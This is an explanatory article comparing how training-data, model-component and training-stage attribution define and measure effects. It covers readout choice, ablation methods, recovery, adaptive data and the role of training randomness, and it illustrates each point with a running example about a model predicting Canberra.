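# Comparing the effects of training data, model components and training steps on a common scale

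## What do data, component and trajectory attribution each measure?

In machine learning, attribution means giving numerical scores to the things that may account for a model's behaviour. Data attribution scores training examples. Component attribution scores parts of the trained network, such as attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, or convolution filters, which respond to local patterns in an image. Trajectory attribution scores training steps, the many small changes made to the network's weights during training. People use these scores to find mislabelled data, edit faults out of a model, and work out which phase of training introduced a bias.

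Every method produces a number. We could compare these numbers to judge whether an answer depends more on an article in the training data, on one attention head or on the last phase of training, but whether that comparison makes sense depends on what each number measures.

Take a small language model that a researcher has trained in two stages, first on general web text and then on a set of questions and answers. On the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model gives "Canberra" a higher score than "Sydney". To study this the researcher picks a readout, the number that stands for the behaviour. Here it is the margin, the raw score (or logit) of "Canberra" minus the raw score of "Sydney", and we can suppose that it equals 2.0. The prompt is the query. The article, head or stage under study is the unit, and its effect has the same form in every case:

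effect = readout with the unit − readout without the unit

With this readout, a positive effect means the unit supports "Canberra". If the readout is loss, a helpful unit has a negative effect, because lower loss is better. Published definitions also differ in the order of subtraction. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the loss without the example from the loss with it in one definition, and does the reverse in another. The larger difficulty is that "without" means something different for each kind of unit.

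### Training on less data

For a training example, "without" means deleting the example and retraining the model from scratch. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces this leave-one-out measure to statistical work from the early 1980s. Measuring it for all *n* examples takes *n* + 1 training runs. In the Canberra case, the researcher removes one encyclopaedia article on Australian cities, repeats both stages, and measures the margin again.

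The new run will usually differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the article. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different margins. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, therefore treat the readout after training as a random variable and study the distribution of models that a training procedure produces from a dataset. Under this definition, the effect is the difference between two average readouts, each taken over many runs, and the researcher's own model is just one possible run.

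Leave-one-out effects can also be zero for examples that clearly matter. If the corpus holds two copies of the article, deleting one may change nothing. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) counts this against the measure, because the copies together are influential. But zero is still the correct value for the effect of deleting only one copy.

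### Running the same weights with a part overridden

Component attribution doesn't require retraining. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) defines the component counterfactual as the model's output after a chosen set of components is ablated. Ablating means overriding the components' parameters in any way, such as setting them to zero or adding random noise. For example, a researcher might zero the weights of one attention head and rerun the prompt. If the margin falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the head's effect is 0.6.

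A component's activation can also be replaced with values other than zero. In activation patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as the typical method, the researcher runs the model on a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted input that does not, then copies a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the corrupted prompt is "The capital of France is", then "without the head" means with the head's activation from that prompt. The same head may have a different effect if the researcher uses a different corrupted prompt.

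Shah and colleagues caution that ablation shifts activations away from the values the rest of the network was trained with, rather than removing the component, so the measured effect includes the damage from that shift. The rest of the network also developed around the head during training, so a component effect doesn't show whether a model trained without the head from the start could have learned the capital of Australia some other way.

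### Removing a stage, tracing an example, perturbing a checkpoint

At least three different procedures go under the name of trajectory attribution, and only one of them removes a part of training.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage as a set of update steps and its effect as the final readout minus the readout the model would have had without those updates. In the counterfactual run, skipped steps leave the weights and the optimiser's memory unchanged, and all other steps proceed as usual. For the Canberra model, the researcher could skip the whole question-and-answer stage. The effect is defined for a single run, with its own data order and settings, and is not averaged over runs.

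Zhang, Du and colleagues skipped training steps in two different ways when they retrained models to check their estimates. For a few inserted or mislabelled batches, they skipped the updates inside the original training loop and let the learning-rate schedule advance as normal. For a full stage, they started the next stage from the checkpoint from before the skipped stage, with the optimiser and the schedule reset. Both are reasonable ways to leave out a stage, but they may give different values for its effect.

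Tracing follows a training example along the run, so the unit is still an example. The best-known method is TracIn, from Garima and colleagues. In its ideal form, with one training example per step, it adds up the drop in the query's loss at each step that uses the example:

TracIn score of *z* = sum, over the steps *t* that use *z*, of (loss before step *t* − loss after step *t*)

Summed over all training examples, these scores equal the total fall in the query's loss over training. The definition doesn't require a second training run or removing anything from the final model. If an update on the encyclopaedia article lowers the loss by 0.3, it adds 0.3 to the article's score, even if the next hundred updates undo the change. Real training uses many examples per step, with no obvious way to divide the step's change in loss among them, so Garima and colleagues approximate each example's score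 as the learning rate times the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient. The practical version computes these products only at saved checkpoints, which, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, may reduce accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also trace individual examples, but they define an example's effect by a true counterfactual, called trajectory-specific leave-one-out. It removes the example from the single iteration that used it, replays every later batch, and compares the final losses with and without the example. The same article can therefore have a different effect early in training than late. They approximate this effect by carrying the example's gradient forward through all the later updates, which TracIn does not do, and combining it with the query's gradient at the end of training. For a language model with 410 million parameters,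 the scores were high for a very short period at the start, stayed low for a long middle stretch, and rose again towards the end. These scores are estimates, because exact values would need a new training run for every removal.

The remaining procedure is to perturb a checkpoint and continue training. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses it on checkpoints of a 77-million-parameter language model. The researchers made a tiny change either to the weights or to one of the two running averages of past gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps, then trained the altered and unaltered copies on identical batches. A weight change of nominal size 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 altered 28 of 200 answers on a benchmark of physical common sense, though accuracy stayed at 56.0%, while the same change at step 4,000 altered none. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues,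 2025) used a related method and found that tiny perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly.

These are real effects of an intervention on training, but they do not fit the with-and-without form very well, because the perturbation has no contribution of its own to remove. The experiment measures how strongly training from that point amplifies a small disturbance. The result is not proportional to the disturbance. When Liu and colleagues varied the size of their weight changes a hundredfold, the later distance between the copies changed little. A checkpoint can therefore be sensitive without being an important stage of training. For example, skipping the steps around step 2,000 might not reduce the Canberra margin at all.

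### Effects, scores and estimands

Most published attributions are attribution scores, which estimate an effect rather than measuring it directly, because retraining a large model thousands of times takes too much compute. These estimates may be wrong, and determining how wrong requires specifying the estimand, the exact counterfactual quantity that the score is meant to estimate.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an estimand for training data attribution by three choices: the behaviour (loss, a logit, a margin), the intervention on the example (removing it, or giving it more weight), and the training process that follows (full retraining, one further step, re-optimisation close to the existing solution). The influence of an example is then the expected change in the behaviour. Two methods can disagree because at least one approximates its estimand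 badly, or because they have different estimands and would disagree even if both were perfect.

To isolate the second kind of disagreement, Li and colleagues used a regularised logistic regression on images of clothing. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the query's logit gave a markedly different order from ranking them by their effect on its loss. The ranking after one gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking implied by a very small change in an example's weight followed by re-optimisation. Random seeds and poor approximation can't explain these differences, because the model has a single best solution and the relevant quantities could be computed accurately. A logistic regression is much simpler than a language model, but a neural network only adds further sources of disagreement.

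Influence functions, the most widely known data attribution method, estimate the leave-one-out effect from the final model alone, and their scores can differ greatly from the actual effect. The score is the product of the query's gradient, the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss) and the training example's gradient. It measures the response to an infinitesimal change in the example's weight. Koh and Liang brought the method to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) and found that the scores closely matched the results of actual retraining for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions, because the loss surface is often flat or curved downward in some directions and training rarely runs to convergence.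 The formula also ignores when an example appeared in training, so *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) judges it unsuitable for estimating the effect of removing an example at a given stage.

The same practice applies to the other units, although Li and colleagues do not extend it to them. For a head, the choices are the readout, the replacement value and the set of prompts. For a stage, they are the readout, which steps to skip, and how to handle the optimiser and schedule afterwards.

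### Predicting the removal of a group

Often the question is about many units at once. A linear surrogate answers it by giving each unit a fixed score and adding. Ilyas and colleagues built such surrogates for training data. They drew random subsets of the training set, trained a model on each, recorded the readout for a given query, and fitted a linear regression whose inputs were ones and zeros marking which examples each subset contained:

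predicted readout for subset *S*′ = *b* + sum of the scores *w* of the examples in *S*′

The predicted effect of removing a group is then the sum of its members' scores. For a standard set of 50,000 small images, 300,000 networks were trained, each on a random half of the data. On new random subsets, the predictions correlated with the average readout at above 0.99. The surrogates were also useful well outside those random subsets. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen with the surrogate was enough to make the model misclassify that test image.

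Shah and colleagues' method, COAR, fits the same kind of regression to random ablations of components. Zhang, Du and colleagues use a first-order approximation to score each step in a stage, then add up the scores to estimate the stage's effect.

A surrogate's score measures an average effect over many possible training sets, most of them very unlike the full one, and is easy to mistake for a leave-one-out effect. Suppose the fact about Canberra stands in two articles, and the margin is 2 if the training data include at least one of them and 0 if they include neither. Each article then has a leave-one-out effect of zero. In a regression over random halves of the data, an article adds 2 when the other is absent, about half the time, and nothing when the other is present, so each gets a score of about 1. The surrogate correctly predicts a fall of 2 from removing both articles, but wrongly predicts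 a fall of 1 from removing one. Adding the leave-one-out effects correctly predicts no fall from removing one article, but wrongly predicts no fall from removing both.

### The case for a unified view

The position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution to input features (the words or pixels given to a model), to training data and to components are versions of one problem. In each, a function assigns scores to the elements of a set for a given output. The three fields arose separately and have different vocabularies, but according to the paper they rely on the same techniques. Part of the evidence is that the same regression works for training examples and for convolution filters.

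| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of an image and run the model again | Leave out an example and retrain | Patch an activation and run the model again |
| Gradient | Derivative of the output with respect to the input | Dot product of the gradients for a training example and a query | Change in an activation times the derivative with respect to it |
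| Linear approximation | Regression on altered copies of one input (LIME) | Regression on training subsets (datamodels) | Regression on ablated subsets (COAR) |

The paper's full scheme has finer rows, including one for methods based on Shapley values from game theory. It also has several empty cells, most of which Zhang, Han and colleagues propose as research ideas. They also present the opposing view, that the fields have benefited from developing separately and may continue to, and they acknowledge that some methods fall outside the three techniques. The paper is convincing as an account of method, and the transfer of datamodels to components is a good example of what they recommend.

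The scores in the gradient row are not necessarily on a common scale. A TracIn-style score for the encyclopaedia article estimates how much one training step on the article would change the loss on the Canberra prompt. A patching score for a head estimates how much the readout would change if the head's activation were replaced with its activation from another, corrupted prompt. With the same readout, both scores have the same nominal unit. But the article's score is proportional to the learning rate in the formula, and the head's score depends on which corrupted prompt is used. Neither choice affects the other score, so using gradients for both does not determine how to convert between them.

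Regression has the same limitation. A score of 0.2 for an article means an average effect of 0.2 logits across newly trained models, while the same score for a head means an effect of 0.2 logits in one frozen model with some fraction of its other parts also switched off.

None of this contradicts the position paper, whose claim is about techniques and concepts. Zhang, Han and colleagues note that methods of all three types compute gradients "for different purposes with different objectives". They suggest that a single theory of function approximation might one day cover all three. In their sketch of that theory, however, data attribution approximates the model's weights and component attribution approximates its predictions, so the two would still describe different outputs.

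The scheme also has no category for training stages. It correctly lists TracIn and its relatives under data attribution, since they score examples. Later work by Zhang, Du and colleagues treated stages as units, and a stage is more than a set of examples. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, only the learning rate changed between two stages, falling tenfold, and the estimated effects of the later steps shrank.

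## Why can raw effects not be compared as they stand?

Suppose the researcher with the Canberra model has measured all three kinds of effect. Leaving out the encyclopaedia article lowers the margin by 0.02 logits on average, zeroing the attention head lowers it by 0.6 logits, and skipping the question-and-answer stage lowers it by 1.5 logits. These numbers depend on the choice of readout, the size of each unit, how roughly the intervention disturbs the model, and whether anything can adjust afterwards, as well as on how much each part matters. The researcher therefore can't conclude from them alone that the stage matters most and the article hardly at all.

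### The readout changes the size of an effect

A language model converts logits into probabilities. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Canberra" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

and the loss is −log p. The probability curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so the same fall of 2 logits has very different results depending on where it starts:

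| Margin, before → after | Probability of "Canberra" | Fall in probability | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 8 | 99.995% → 99.97% | 0.03 points | 0.0003 |
| 6 → 4 | 99.8% → 98.2% | 1.6 points | 0.016 |
| 2 → 0 | 88.1% → 50.0% | 38 points | 0.57 |
| −2 → −4 | 11.9% → 1.8% | 10 points | 1.89 |

The effect that starts from a margin of 2 is the largest when measured in probability, but the one that starts from a wrong answer is larger when measured in loss. The log-probability of the answer is the loss with the opposite sign, so each effect has the same size on both of these measures.

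Real models are often on the flat part of the curve. For a task of choosing between two names, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. If those are the only two possible answers, reducing the difference by 2 lowers the likelier name's probability by about 15 percentage points, while increasing it by 2 raises that probability by only 2.5 points. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01. The same change is about 9.2 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which equals the margin when there are only two answers.

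This affects comparisons across kinds of unit because their effects are measured from different baselines. The head's effect is measured from the researcher's own model, which has a margin of 2.0. The article's effect is an average over newly trained models. If the researcher estimates it with datamodels, those models have seen only part of the data and probably have a lower margin. Equal changes in logits would then produce unequal changes in loss.

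The margin avoids this problem but has others. Suppose a head responds to the word "Australia" and raises the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" by the same amount. Its effect on the margin between them is zero, although it makes "Canberra" more likely compared with "Paris" or "banana". Definitions of the margin also vary. Shah and colleagues subtract the highest logit of any wrong answer, so the answer they subtract may change from "Sydney" to "Melbourne" when they ablate a component. Some studies of components instead measure how far the ablated model's predictions move from the original ones. That distance is never negative, so it can't distinguish a head that makes "Canberra" more likely from one that makes it less likely.

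The choice of readout can change an experiment's conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes patching experiments on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, with effects measured at each token (a word or piece of a word). A ratio measured how strongly the effects favoured the last token of the subject. When prompts were corrupted by swapping tokens, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. When they were corrupted by random noise, it was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the effects favoured that token only when measured in probability.

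The same issue arises for training data, where gradients take the place of measured changes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that the gradient of the usual loss is the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token. If p is 0.999, the factor is 0.001, and the token contributes almost nothing to the score. To test whether this matters, they fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, so that they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. In one case, a document that stated the fact ranked 582nd of 1,000 with the usual loss and first with the log-odds version. On an outside benchmark of real facts that checks attributions by retraining, the change improved all three methods tested, by up to a factor of 4.9.

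Loss can still be the right readout for some purposes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a search for training text that teaches a model grammar, using a loss that has a similar weighting by design. Each pair of sentences has a margin, which is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The pair gets less weight the more confidently the model already gets it right, with a weight of 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. This weighting suits a search for data that would strengthen weak preferences, but it would be a poor choice for finding out where a secure preference came from.

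For components, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that a learned attribution method generally worked better with logit difference as its training objective than with the alternatives, including the usual loss. The paper's default evaluation also uses logit difference, which may have favoured that objective.

### Articles, heads and stages differ in size

A single image in a training set of 50,000 is 0.002% of the data. GPT-2-small, a language model often used in this research, has 144 attention heads, so one head is about 0.7% of them. If the question-and-answer stage of the Canberra model takes 5,000 of 20,000 training steps, it is a quarter of training. Even if all units of the same kind contributed equally, the stage would have a far larger effect than a single training article.

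These sizes also depend partly on the level of detail a researcher chooses to study, as Shah and colleagues point out. They divided a small image classifier into 2,306 convolution filters, a larger one into 22,720, and a vision transformer into 82,944 rows of weight matrices. The same transformer has 12 blocks, each with 6,912 of those rows. A researcher who scores blocks will report far larger effects than one who scores rows, even for the same network and images.

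Data can also be divided into different units, such as a token, a sentence, an article, or every article that mentions Canberra. Yu and colleagues found that the evidence for a fact usually lay in a few tokens of a document. Standard methods average over all the tokens, so a long document can score low even if one sentence in it is decisive. In one test, each fact appeared in 50 documents, and other documents imitated the form of the question without containing the answer. The researchers ranked the documents with a simple gradient method and counted how many of the 50 correct ones were in the top 50. Averaging over all tokens recovered 1%. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document recovered 30%, switching to log-odds recovered 35%, and doing both recovered all of them.

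Dividing each effect by the size of its unit does not make the effects comparable, because articles, heads and steps have no common measure of size, and effects don't grow in proportion to size. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the second problem with two components, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Disrupting one has no effect and disrupting both breaks the behaviour, so the effect per component is zero for a unit of one component and large for a unit of two. The two articles about Canberra in the previous section behave in the same way.

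### Ablation methods disturb the model to different degrees

Four common ways of replacing a head's output don't depend on the prompt:

- **Zero ablation** sets the head's output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses its average output over a set of prompts.
- **Resampling** uses its output on another prompt, drawn at random.
- **Optimal ablation** uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions, on average, as close as possible to the original ones.

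Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last of these. They argue that a replacement can harm the model's predictions in two ways. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the head carried. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. In their simplest example, a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without the component's information, the classifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. If it instead receives the component's value from the other input, it gives the wrong answer a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

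Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing. Its effect cannot exceed that of the other three methods, because they insert either one constant or a random mixture of constants, and the optimal constant does at least as well as any of these. In practice, the researchers search for the optimal constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (the layers that process each position separately) and measured how much the predictions changed. They also tried counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching that replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

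| Ablation | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The average effects of zero ablation, resampling and mean ablation are within a factor of 1.5 of each other, but the average effect of optimal ablation is 12 to 17 times smaller. For the median component, the information it carries can explain at most 11% of its zero-ablation effect, and the rest comes from the replacement. The methods also rank the components differently, and zero ablation agrees much less with counterfactual ablation than the other methods do.

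The optimal and counterfactual effects are almost equal for the median component, but the average counterfactual effect is more than eight times the average optimal effect. A few components must therefore have very large counterfactual effects.

Li and Janson treat optimal ablation as the right measure of importance, and it is right for their starting question of how well the model could have done on the task without the component. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching from a corrupted prompt, because the researcher can change one detail and keep everything else fixed. Patching from "The capital of France is" finds the parts of the model that distinguish Australia from France, and leaves out the parts that only recognise a question about capitals. Li and Janson reply that someone has to invent a corrupted prompt for each task, and that many tasks have no suitable one. For example,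 adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one place, so the activations no longer line up. The two approaches measure different things, and neither gives the one true effect of a head.

The set of prompts also matters. Resampling did relatively little damage on a second task where all the prompts followed one template. It did much more on the name task, where the templates varied and a random prompt could differ at nearly every word. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was so aggressive that the researchers had to keep more components in a reduced model to maintain good performance.

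An informal experiment from 2026 shows that the choice of ablation method can even reverse the direction of an effect. An independent researcher studied layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activations down into thousands of simpler features. One feature responded to repeated words. Zero-ablating one attention head cut this feature by 57%, which suggested that the head drove it, but mean-ablating the same head raised the feature by 7%. Ablating a different head cut another feature by about 30% under both methods. The experiment covered one layer of one model, on artificial sequences and without resampling, and the researcher warned against relying on the exact sizes. Even so, it shows that a finding from zero ablation needs checking with at least one other method.

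The measured effect also depends on the direction of patching. A researcher can copy a corrupted activation into a clean run and see what breaks, or copy a clean activation into a corrupted run and see what recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If the answer needs two components together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one does not break it.

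This problem affects training data attribution less. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the process to be predicted as choosing the data, training a model and evaluating it. The model without the encyclopaedia article is therefore an ordinary trained model that has seen slightly less text. Part of the head's 0.6 may come from the unfamiliar activations that ablation causes, but none of the article's 0.02 does. Skipping a training stage is an intermediate case, because the result is a trained model, but a later stage may start from weights that it wasn't designed for.

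### Some interventions leave room for recovery

When a researcher ablates a head, the weights of the other heads don't change, so the model can't learn a new way to the answer, but it may already have another. In some models, backup heads that are normally inactive compensate when a main head fails, within a single run and without any training. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. A head that adds 1.0 to the margin would then have a measured effect of only 0.3.

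Retraining allows much more, because a model that never sees the encyclopaedia article may still learn the fact from a second copy, a travel guide or a news report. Real training data repeat facts in this way, so Yu and colleagues included up to 50 differently worded documents for each fact in their benchmark. The article's effect of 0.02 therefore doesn't mean that the original model learned little from it.

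Later training can also compensate for an earlier change. If the researcher skips an early stage and the later stages contain similar material, the model may learn it from them before the final measurement. If the researcher skips the final stage, the model has no later training to learn from, so two stages that taught the model the same amount can have very different effects. Sometimes, though, later training amplifies an early disturbance instead of correcting it.

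A single head can thus have at least three effects on the Canberra margin. The researcher can ablate it and measure at once, ablate it and continue training before measuring, or train a model that lacks the head from the start. The third option is the closest counterpart to leaving out an article, but it takes much more compute, and most studies of components report only the immediate effect. Comparing that effect with the effect of retraining without an article tends to make components look more important than data, because the model has almost no chance to compensate for the ablation but every chance to compensate for the missing article.

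### Changing the model may change its later data

So far, removing something has left the rest of the training data unchanged. That is realistic for a fixed collection of text, but not when the model helps to produce its own training data. Suppose the Canberra model's second stage trains it on its own answers, which a grader marks as right or wrong. Without the encyclopaedia article, the model might answer "Sydney" more often at the start of this stage and so receive different feedback from then on.

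Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two counterfactuals for this situation. Both change the weight of one training event, where a weight of zero means that the model observed the event but didn't learn from it. In replay, the altered model then trains on the data that the original run recorded. In recollection (Rege's term is conditional intervention), it collects new data of its own. For small changes in the weight, the two are related as follows:

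effect with recollection = average effect with replay + effect of the change in which data the model collects

With a fixed dataset, the last term is zero and the two effects agree on average. In adaptive learning, they can have opposite signs. Rege proves this for a bandit, a simple program that repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. The program starts with a one-quarter probability of choosing option A. It chooses A, receives a reward, and raises that probability to one half, then makes one more choice and one more update. The readout is the final probability of choosing A, and the question is how it would change if the first update had slightly more weight.

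In both counterfactuals, the extra weight makes A slightly more likely before the second choice. With recollection, the program therefore chooses A more often, is rewarded again, and moves further towards A. With replay, the second choice is fixed. Because the update rule divides each reward by the probability of the chosen option, the second push towards A is smaller if the recorded choice is A. If the recorded choice is the other option, the push away from A is larger. When the second learning rate is high and both options are nearly always rewarded, these changes outweigh the initial increase in A's probability. For example, with a learning rate of 1.5 and rewards 100% of the time for A and 95% of the time for the other option, Rege's formulas give an effect of about −0.017 per unit of weight with replay and +0.225 with recollection.

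Rege also explains the reversal with a more intuitive story, in which the first choice earns nothing and the lack of reward steers the program towards the better option. That story doesn't fit the proof's update rule, which leaves the program unchanged after a choice without a reward, but the proof doesn't depend on the story. The example is very small, with two choices and a large learning rate. Rege shows that the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the steps are small and neither option's probability comes close to zero or one. The proof establishes that replay can give the wrong sign, but not that it often does when people train language models.

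A better replay method can't solve the problem. Rege constructs environments that agree on the outcome of every possible replay but differ in the effect with recollection. No recording of the original run shows how the environment would respond to a changed model. However, if the model influences its future data only through its choices, and the researcher knows the probabilities of those choices, the researcher can reweight the recorded data to estimate what the altered model would have collected. This requires that the original run could have produced the same data.

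For this reason Rege wants researchers to settle three things before they choose a method: the unit, what happens to later data, and the quantity they evaluate at the end. Someone who chooses the method first makes these choices by accident. For example, TracIn and influence functions treat the training data as fixed. If a researcher applies either of them to the self-graded Canberra model, the article's score leaves out every answer the model would have given differently without the article.

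## How large are the effects beside the randomness of training?

Chance may account for part of a measured effect, whatever readout, unit and treatment of later data the researcher chooses. Suppose that two training runs of the Canberra model on identical data typically give margins a few tenths of a logit apart. The question-and-answer stage's effect of 1.5 logits is much larger than this difference. The encyclopaedia article's effect of 0.02 is so much smaller that only an average over many runs could reveal it. This comparison doesn't apply to the attention head's effect of 0.6, because the researcher measured it without retraining the model.

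### A fixed model has no training noise

Ablating a head in a trained model need not involve any random choices. Zeroing the head's output again lowers the margin by the same 0.6, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Mean ablation is just as repeatable once the prompts used to compute the mean are fixed.

The effect varies with the query. The head might add 0.6 to the margin for Australia, 0.9 for Brazil and nothing for France, so the uncertainty of an average over capitals depends on how many countries the researcher tries. Resampling adds more variation, because each randomly drawn replacement gives a slightly different effect. The researcher can reduce this variation as far as they like by drawing more replacements, each of which takes only one more run of the finished model.

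The 0.6 is exact for this model, but it doesn't show how the head would behave in another training run. With a different seed, the head in the same position might do a different job, since the heads in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes.

### One run or the average of many

To measure the article's effect, the researcher needs a second training run, and the result depends on which random choices the two runs share. Write *Y*(*s*) for the margin after training on all the data with seed *s*, and *Y*₋(*s*) for the margin after training without the article with the same seed. Two different effects follow:

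effect in run *s* = *Y*(*s*) − *Y*₋(*s*)

average effect = average of *Y* over seeds − average of *Y*₋ over seeds

The effect in run *s* is how one particular model would have differed if the article had been missing and every other choice in its training had stayed the same. The average effect describes how the article changes the models that the training procedure tends to produce.

*Datamodels* averages effects over training runs, while Zhang, Du and colleagues and Wang and colleagues define them in a single run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* also uses the average. To check scores against it, the researchers trained models on 100 random subsets of the data, between 5 and 100 times per subset.

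The average effect across training runs can differ greatly from the effect in a single run. Suppose that in 49 runs out of 50, an article about Canberra makes no difference because the model learns about Canberra from other documents, and in the remaining run the article has an effect of one logit. The average effect is 0.02 logits, although the effect in each run is either zero or one.

Conversely, removing the article might shift the margin by 0.2 in one run and by −0.2 in the next, because the change slightly altered the course of training. Each shift is a real effect of the removal, but removing an unrelated article might have done the same. An effect measured in a single run therefore needs to be compared with the effect of a matched random intervention. The researcher removes an unrelated article of the same length from the same place in training and measures how far the margin moves.

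### Detecting the loss of one example

Earlier researchers had found little agreement between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects in neural networks, which seemed to count against influence functions. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that noisy training can produce this disagreement even when the predictions are good. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so it takes many samples to distinguish the distributions with and without that example.

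They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight inputs. They removed single examples, retrained, and recorded the network's output on a fixed query. They predicted these outputs with unrolled differentiation, which calculates how a small change in an example's weight would carry through every training step to the final model. For a given trained model, it predicts what the same training run would have produced without the example.

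On single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When the researchers averaged both over more seeds, the correlation rose, and it approached 90% with hundreds of seeds. They chose the seeds for the full-data models and the retrained models independently, so the result doesn't depend on pairing runs.

The averages would be unlikely to agree so well if single examples had no systematic effect. These effects were very small compared with the spread between runs. The experiment used only one small regression network, so it can't establish why the predictions failed elsewhere, but it shows that a near-zero correlation on single runs is weak evidence against an attribution method.

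Mlodozeniec and colleagues also point out that a training example can change the distribution of readouts without changing its average much. They measure influence by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. In a toy curve-fitting problem, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A different example had the most influence on the mean.

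The same researchers ranked random subsets of real training data by each measure. The rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance shared about half of their top tenth (47% for the concrete data and 54% for handwritten digits). The rankings by mean and by variance shared only 8% and 11%, roughly what two unrelated rankings would share by chance. Part of that disagreement may be sampling error, because a variance takes more runs to estimate well than a mean. Still, the spread between runs depends partly on the training data, so removing an example may change it.

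### What pairing seeds does

Retraining hundreds of times per example is feasible for a tiny network but not for a large one. Researchers can reduce the number of retrainings needed by training both models in a comparison with the same seed. If an unlucky initialisation lowers both margins by 0.3, the difference between them does not change.

The gain depends on how closely the two margins move together. Let σ be the standard deviation of the margin between runs, which we can take to be the same with and without the article, and let *r* be the correlation between *Y*(*s*) and *Y*₋(*s*). The variance of the estimated average effect is

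with *n* independent runs on each side: 2σ² / *n*

with *n* pairs: 2σ²(1 − *r*) / *n*

Suppose σ is 0.3 logits and the researcher wants a standard error of 0.01, half the article's effect of 0.02. Independent seeds would require 1,800 runs on each side. Pairing the runs would reduce this to 180 if the correlation within pairs were 0.9 and to 18 if it were 0.99, but would not reduce it if the correlation were zero.

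Pairing doesn't change the average effect, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. But the gap between paired runs is the article's effect in one run, while the gap between unrelated runs also includes every other difference between them. The spread of the paired gaps measures how much the article's effect varies from run to run, while the spread of *Y* measures how much the models vary.

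Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used pairing to test leave-one-out predictions on a language model. LoRIF compresses stored gradients so that influence-function scores become practical to compute for large models, and the researchers compared it with LoGRA, the earlier method it builds on. They picked 50 of 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2-small once on all 1,024 sequences and once more for each chosen sequence, leaving out only that sequence, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs.

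All 51 runs within a seed shared the same initial weights, data order and division into batches. The researchers deleted the chosen sequence from its batch, which shrank from eight sequences to seven, and left every other batch unchanged. Moving each later sequence up one place to fill the gap would have slightly changed all the later batches, leaving the paired runs with less in common. The researchers also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and used deterministic computation.

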